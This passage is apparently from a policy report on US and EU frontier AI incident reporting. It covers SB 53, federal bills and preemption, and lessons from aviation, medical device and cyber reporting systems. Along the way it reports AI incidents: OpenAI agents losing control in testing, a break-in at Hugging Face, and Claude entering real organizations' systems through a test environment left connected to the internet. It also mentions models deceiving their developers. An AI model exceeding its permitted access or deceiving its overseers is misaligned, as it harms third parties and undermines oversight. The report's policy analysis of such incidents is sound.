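The companies' concern about rivals is reasonable, because if Anthropic paused for six months and its competitors did not, one of them might develop the same dangerous capability, perhaps with weaker safeguards. But each company can use the others as an excuse, and a promise that lapses when a rival behaves badly gives the public little protection when it matters most. The concern is also a better argument for binding rules on every company than for letting each one decide.

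SB 53 doesn't prevent a company from changing its framework, but the company must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Suppose a framework requires a pause in training if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a model meets that condition on 1 March. The company could remove the rule on 2 March, continue training on 3 March and publish its justification on 1 April. It would probably comply with SB 53 if it had followed its own procedure for updating the framework and hadn't misled anyone in the meantime.

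The act requires a framework to describe when and how the company will update it, so critics can also check whether the company follows that procedure. A company that had promised a board vote before any change couldn't lawfully let a product manager delete the pause rule without one. But the company can choose an easier procedure when it writes the framework.

European signatories have less freedom because the AI Office sees each updated framework in full and can challenge the new version if it no longer meets the AI Act. California's attorney general can object if a framework leaves out a required subject or if the company breaks it, but SB 53 doesn't limit how much risk a framework may accept.

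Enforcement may encourage companies to promise less. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own specific pause rule risked little beyond some embarrassment. Now it could face a lawsuit, so a cautious lawyer might prefer "we will consider pausing" to "we will pause". Customers, employees and other companies can press developers to promise more, but a legal minimum set by someone other than the developer would be more dependable.

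### Proposals in Congress

The accord allows for later regulation. Its signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". On the day they signed it, the Senate could have passed stricter rules but did not.

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill he had written with Brian Schatz of Hawaii. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. So the bill did not advance, and the Senate did not vote on its contents. Cruz said the bill would give the Commerce Department and a new safety board too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges".

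Cruz was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that seems to come from the same talks. The draft would impose a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, which is close to California's definition of a catastrophe.

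| Proposal | What the government would receive | How it could act | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner–Schatz bill | Access to new models at least 45 days before release; incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if an incident poses an imminent threat to national security | A board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards | Apparently none |
| Draft by Senate negotiators | Reporting terms not yet clear | It could block unsafe models | It would override state AI laws |
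| Anthropic's draft | Press accounts mention evaluators but no deadline for incident reports | The Commerce Department could block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | It would override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

The Warner–Schatz bill has the clearest reporting duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act and says a violation could cost up to $250,000 a day. At that rate, a company that ignored a rule for a month would owe about $7.5 million, which is more than California's maximum for a single violation but modest for the largest developers. The daily charge would matter more to a company deciding whether to keep resisting.

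Anthropic's draft would make the government's job harder by requiring it to show that a catastrophe was imminent. An AI model that could help design a pathogen might be very dangerous long before anyone tried to use it that way, but a judge might not consider the danger imminent. Court review would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, which Anthropic had reason to worry about after the withdrawal of Fable 5. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic called its own wording on state law "not precise enough".

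OpenAI proposed a different route in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a national framework. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and would also support some state legislation (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). National rules would suit OpenAI, which already has to follow similar rules in California, because they would bind its competitors everywhere and spare it from tracking 50 state versions.

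Several other proposals would give officials information before anything goes wrong. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced on 25 June, that would make developers report a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, they might have to report that a model is very good at hacking, which isn't an incident under the state laws. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes a 2025 Senate bill that would make developers send product information to the Energy Department before deployment. Hawley, a Republican, renewed his call for mandatory testing in a newspaper article on the day of the White House accord.

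### What would happen to the state laws

A federal law can preempt state law, which stops states from enforcing their own rules on the subject. How much state law it displaces depends on its wording. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, is the text of that draft. It includes sections on governing frontier AI and on CAISI, the federal testing body.

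According to Mills, the House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years but leave states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. SB 53's rules on safety frameworks look like regulation of development, so the draft would probably suspend them. A state law on how chatbots talk to children would probably stay in force. Incident reporting is harder to classify, because an incident can happen during training, inside the company or in a customer's product.

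Cruz wants federal standards to deal with what he calls a "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. Developers do face some duplication. From January, the same accident could require reports to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, and each state has its own rule for when that period begins. A single federal report could save lawyers' time and let engineers get back to fixing the problem.

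Schatz has taken the opposite side. His office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* announced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's executive order against state regulation of AI. This fits with Cruz's complaint that federal standards must address state laws, which suggests that the Warner–Schatz bill would have left those state laws in place.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked Congress to set minimum federal requirements and let states go further. They argued that the government, not the companies, should set safety standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. They objected that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

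Whether a federal reporting law sets a floor or a ceiling affects how soon officials learn about incidents. The Warner–Schatz bill would normally give companies 30 days to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California and three in New York. Companies would still have to meet the faster state deadlines if Congress adopted the 30-day deadline as a floor, but if it also overrode the state laws, officials would usually hear about a qualifying incident later than they would under those laws.

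A national rule could still produce more reports. The Warner–Schatz bill covers "safety or security incidents", which sounds much broader than the states' critical safety incidents. Depending on its definitions, it might have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in even though nobody was injured. Congress could combine the broader federal definition with New York's 72-hour deadline, but companies would then have to file many more reports before they fully understood what had happened.

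## What governments learn from the reports

A short deadline helps only if the official who receives the report can understand it, ask questions and warn other people. California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026, but by August state officials had apparently learned more about AI incidents from companies' public statements than from required reports.

### Who can read a report

Reports to California go to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES that tracks hacking threats. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to one confidential portal for both incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use. Members of the public can also file incident reports there.

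Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, Cal OES or the attorney general may, but need not, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The act doesn't list other developers, foreign regulators or the victim as possible recipients. If one company reported a flaw in testing software that its rivals also used, Cal OES could probably issue a general warning, but the act gives it no clear authority to send the rivals the report.

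Sharing incident reports matters because Cal OES can't do much about most AI risks by itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which strongly influenced SB 53, predicted that existing regulators would be able to act on some of the problems the reports reveal. Those regulators need to receive the reports to do so.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and even legislators may get redacted copies, according to CalMatters (2025). The state can therefore refuse a journalist's request for a report, but the exemption doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy in a lawsuit, so company lawyers still have a reason to keep reports short.

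New York's DFS office may share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies, including the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover these reports.

California's legislators accepted some of this secrecy to reduce opposition to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that an earlier version would have made developers publish their risk assessments for internal models. Under the final version, developers send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have given the state another check on what companies reported. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects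 that enforcement now depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The annual summary

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and governor with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general must similarly summarize whistleblower reports. New York's first annual report is due a year later.

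With so few companies covered, Cal OES will find it hard to make its report both anonymous and informative. If the report described an agent that lost contact with its operators and injured a warehouse worker, readers could probably work out which company was involved. But other developers would learn almost nothing from a bare count of loss-of-control incidents.

A report of zero incidents would be even harder to interpret. It could mean that no model had caused serious harm, that companies had failed to notice or report incidents, or that everything worrying fell outside the definition of an incident. The act doesn't require Cal OES to include near misses or the quarterly internal-use summaries, although these might show whether risks were growing.

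### How many reports have arrived

Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it has received. At the hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, the deputy director whose division runs the portal, whether any had come in. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that the OpenAI incident had not met the threshold, according to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His answer could mean that Cal OES had received none, but he didn't say so.

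Snow also told legislators that what the state knew about the summer's incidents came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation". His center had since briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and, more than seven months after the law took effect, was still writing its procedures for responding to serious reports.

Bauer-Kahan suggested that OpenAI's promised public account of the break-in would probably help the state more than a report under SB 53. She had a point, since the law requires only a few lines and OpenAI was bringing in outside investigators. But OpenAI chose what the investigators could study, and another company might not publish an account at all.

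The European Commission has confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, but there appears to be no public total of the incident reports its AI Office has received.

### Who reads them

A law's practical impact is "heavily shaped by how you implement it", according to Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California policy report, quoted in CalMatters. The available staffing figures suggest that regulators are still some way from ready.

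| Office | What is known about its capacity |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of them working on AI safety |
| New York's DFS office | First full-time hire announced in September 2026; large developers will pay its costs, but the total is not known |
| Cal OES | No figures for AI staff or budget in Snow's testimony; it has hired at least one AI policy researcher |

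The researcher is Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 while at Oxford. The state has to compete with AI companies for such people. According to Singer and colleagues, another of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

California's choice of a cybersecurity center to receive the reports makes sense for hacking incidents. The Governor of California (2026) describes the center as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence, and Snow said it works directly with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency. The center is a less obvious place to send a report about a model that helped with a biological weapon or deceived its developer. Its staff could ask specialists elsewhere, but the act doesn't give Cal OES the power to demand logs or answers from the company.

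### What older reporting systems do differently

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have reporting systems that AI regulators could borrow from. The table compares California's law with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), medical device reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA).

| | Aviation (ASRS) | Medical devices (FDA) | Cybersecurity (CIRCIA) | AI (SB 53) |
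|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily | Manufacturers and hospitals | Operators of critical infrastructure that suffer an attack | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Any safety problem, including near misses | Deaths and serious injuries; manufacturers also report dangerous malfunctions | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | Critical safety incidents, most of which require actual harm |
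| Usual deadline | 10 days, to qualify for relief from penalties | 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | 15 days |
| What the public sees | Individual reports without names | Individual reports that name the product | Anonymized findings every quarter | An anonymized summary every year |

The CIRCIA column describes what the law provides for. Its reporting duties begin only when a final rule takes effect.

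### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The government set up ASRS in response. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA has received the reports since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report for details before removing that person's name. The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that involved no crime or accident if the pilot reported it within 10 days and has had no other violation in the past five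 years.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has collected about two million reports. Because filing is voluntary, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), a review of reporting systems outside medicine, found that near misses happen 3 to 300 times as often as harmful events. A regulator that waits for injuries therefore has far fewer cases to study.

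A warning similar to United's had a better result in the AI industry in 2026. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found three cases in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems. An outside evaluator had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access.

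Parts of aviation's reporting system would work for AI. Like NASA, Cal OES can't fine anyone who reports. But it may pass a report to other state agencies, probably including the attorney general, who can sue. An agency that was legally barred from passing reports on, except after serious harm or deliberate misconduct, might hear about more near misses.

Anonymity would be much harder to copy, because only a handful of companies could have filed a report about a new frontier model, whereas there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Immunity would also need a different design, since a pilot's mistake is usually the pilot's own, but a model's escape from a test environment may result from a company's decision to save money. The condition that a violation must be unintentional could exclude some of those cases, but investigators would need internal records to identify them.

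### Medical devices

The FDA's experience shows how many problems a regulator can miss even when reporting is mandatory. In 1986, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that less than 1% of medical device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The more serious the problem, the less likely the agency was to hear of it. Manufacturers already had to report problems, but hospitals often didn't tell the manufacturer or the FDA about them. In 1990, Congress required hospitals to report too.

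The FDA now gets more than two million device reports a year, so the old figure is a poor guide to current rates. Late reporting is still a problem. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturers' reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% clearly met the 30-day deadline, and 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

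AI reporting has the same weakness as medical device reporting before 1990, because the company required to report harm may not see it. If a frontier model causes an accident inside a factory's scheduling software, the factory may blame the software supplier and never learn which model was involved. California lets members of the public report such an accident but doesn't require business customers to.

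An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over device makers because it can search its logs, as Anthropic did, without waiting for a customer to complain. This works only if the developer keeps the logs and knows what to look for, and it doesn't work for models that customers run on their own computers.

### Cybersecurity

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022 so that the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could spot attacks spreading from one organization to the next. A company has 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believes one has occurred, as under New York's AI law. Unlike the state AI laws, CIRCIA can require a report even if no one was hurt.

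CISA's proposed rule of April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organizations. The agency expected roughly 210,000 reports over about a decade, at a total cost of $2.6 billion to industry and government. Many companies objected that the rule was too broad and duplicated other requirements. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the target to May 2026. That date has also passed, so a company would need to check with CISA whether a final rule is now in force.

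The most useful part of CIRCIA for AI is probably its legal protection. Government bodies generally can't use information they obtained solely through a CIRCIA report to take enforcement action against the company that filed it, and the report can't serve as evidence in a lawsuit. The protection covers the report and not the underlying facts, so a prosecutor who finds the same logs elsewhere can still use them. CISA can subpoena a company that doesn't report, and the protection doesn't apply to information obtained that way. A company therefore gains something by reporting promptly under CIRCIA, while SB 53 offers no comparable benefit.

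CIRCIA also assumes that the victim can tell the government more than the attacker will. When a developer's AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the developer may have the agent's complete logs and a reason to cooperate. An AI reporting law should get information from both the developer and the victim, but California's doesn't require the victim to report.

### Near misses and the volume of reports

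*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which drew on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, puts the policy goal first among seven design choices. A regulator that mainly wants to learn needs many candid reports, including reports of failures that hurt nobody, while one that mainly wants to enforce the law needs evidence against named companies. California is trying to use the same short form for both purposes.

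One argument for a high reporting threshold is workload. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If eight developers each reported 80 such cases a year, Cal OES would have 640 reports to read. At two working days each, that would take about six full-time staff. This seems affordable for a state of California's size, unless developers also had to report every ignored instruction.

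A regulator could limit the work by asking for immediate reports of serious events and a quarterly list of near misses. California could use its existing confidential channel for quarterly summaries. Companies would have less reason to avoid looking for near misses if they had some protection from penalties for them, as in aviation.

On 18 November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended expanding incident reporting, after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown of a model. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked in August for the law to be strengthened (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The agency's proposals are only recommendations, and Governor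 Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

A wider definition of an incident may not be enough, because SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with non-frontier models but doesn't require it. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model. She suggested that legislators consider lowering the training-compute threshold, which would extend the law to more models and probably more companies.

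### Secrecy and learning from other companies' mistakes

Developers that expect their reports to become public will probably write less, for fear of exposing a security flaw or helping a plaintiff.

But Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI had disclosed the problem publicly. If OpenAI had only filed a confidential report with California, Anthropic might have learned of the problem from an anonymous line in the 2027 summary, or not at all. In the meantime, its models could have kept entering other organizations' systems.

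Medical devices show the danger of hiding reports from people who could use them. In 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some manufacturers file large numbers of reports outside its public database. For 2016, the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden database held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers far more reliable than they were. The FDA ended the program and released the data in 2019.

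Regulators could keep the company's report confidential but quickly publish the technical lesson, such as a warning that a common test setup leaves an internet connection open. They could name the developer once it had fixed the problem. CIRCIA's quarterly findings are closer to this than California's yearly summary, though three months is still a long time to wait for a warning about a flaw that several laboratories may share.

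Developers already fill some of the gap by sharing information informally. John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told the August hearing that the company had begun telling CAISI and its British counterpart what it had learned from the break-in. That helps the two institutes advise other developers, but Californian officials can't be sure of receiving the same information.

### Accepting a federal report instead

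A single federal channel would save companies from reporting the same accident to several states. Duplication is much greater in cybersecurity than in AI. In 2023, a federal council counted 45 cyber incident reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 federal agencies.

One argument for keeping more than one recipient is that a state with its own copy of a report could still act if a federal agency ignored the report or kept it secret for political reasons. The White House's refusal to release its model-testing framework makes that concern more credible. The drawback is that engineers who are still trying to contain an incident may have to answer questions from two agencies.

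Both states have left room for a compromise that wouldn't require Congress to override their laws. In California, it would work like this:

1. Cal OES designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document by adopting a rule. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
2. A developer tells Cal OES that it will follow the federal standard instead.
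3. If the developer meets that standard, it has complied with California's reporting rule. If it doesn't, it has broken California's law.
4. If the federal standard becomes too weak, Cal OES must withdraw the designation.

The third step could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Suppose the White House asked developers to report incidents to CAISI within 72 hours but set no penalty. If California designated that guidance and a large developer chose to follow it, the state's attorney general could sue the developer for missing the federal deadline.

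However, California might not find out that a developer had missed it, because the act says a qualifying federal standard doesn't need to require a report to the state. Cal OES might therefore not learn of incidents it now has a right to hear about, and its annual summary, which covers incidents it has reviewed, could leave them out. New York avoids this by requiring developers to send the DFS office a copy of each federal report, as Davis Polk notes.

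No federal standard qualified as equivalent to California's when Davis Polk wrote its analysis. CIRCIA probably wouldn't qualify, even with a final rule in force, because it deals with attacks on critical infrastructure and wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer or helped someone make a biological weapon. The Warner–Schatz bill's normal 30-day deadline would probably be too long. If California expands its definition of an incident, as the November report recommends, a federal standard will have to cover more to count as equivalent.
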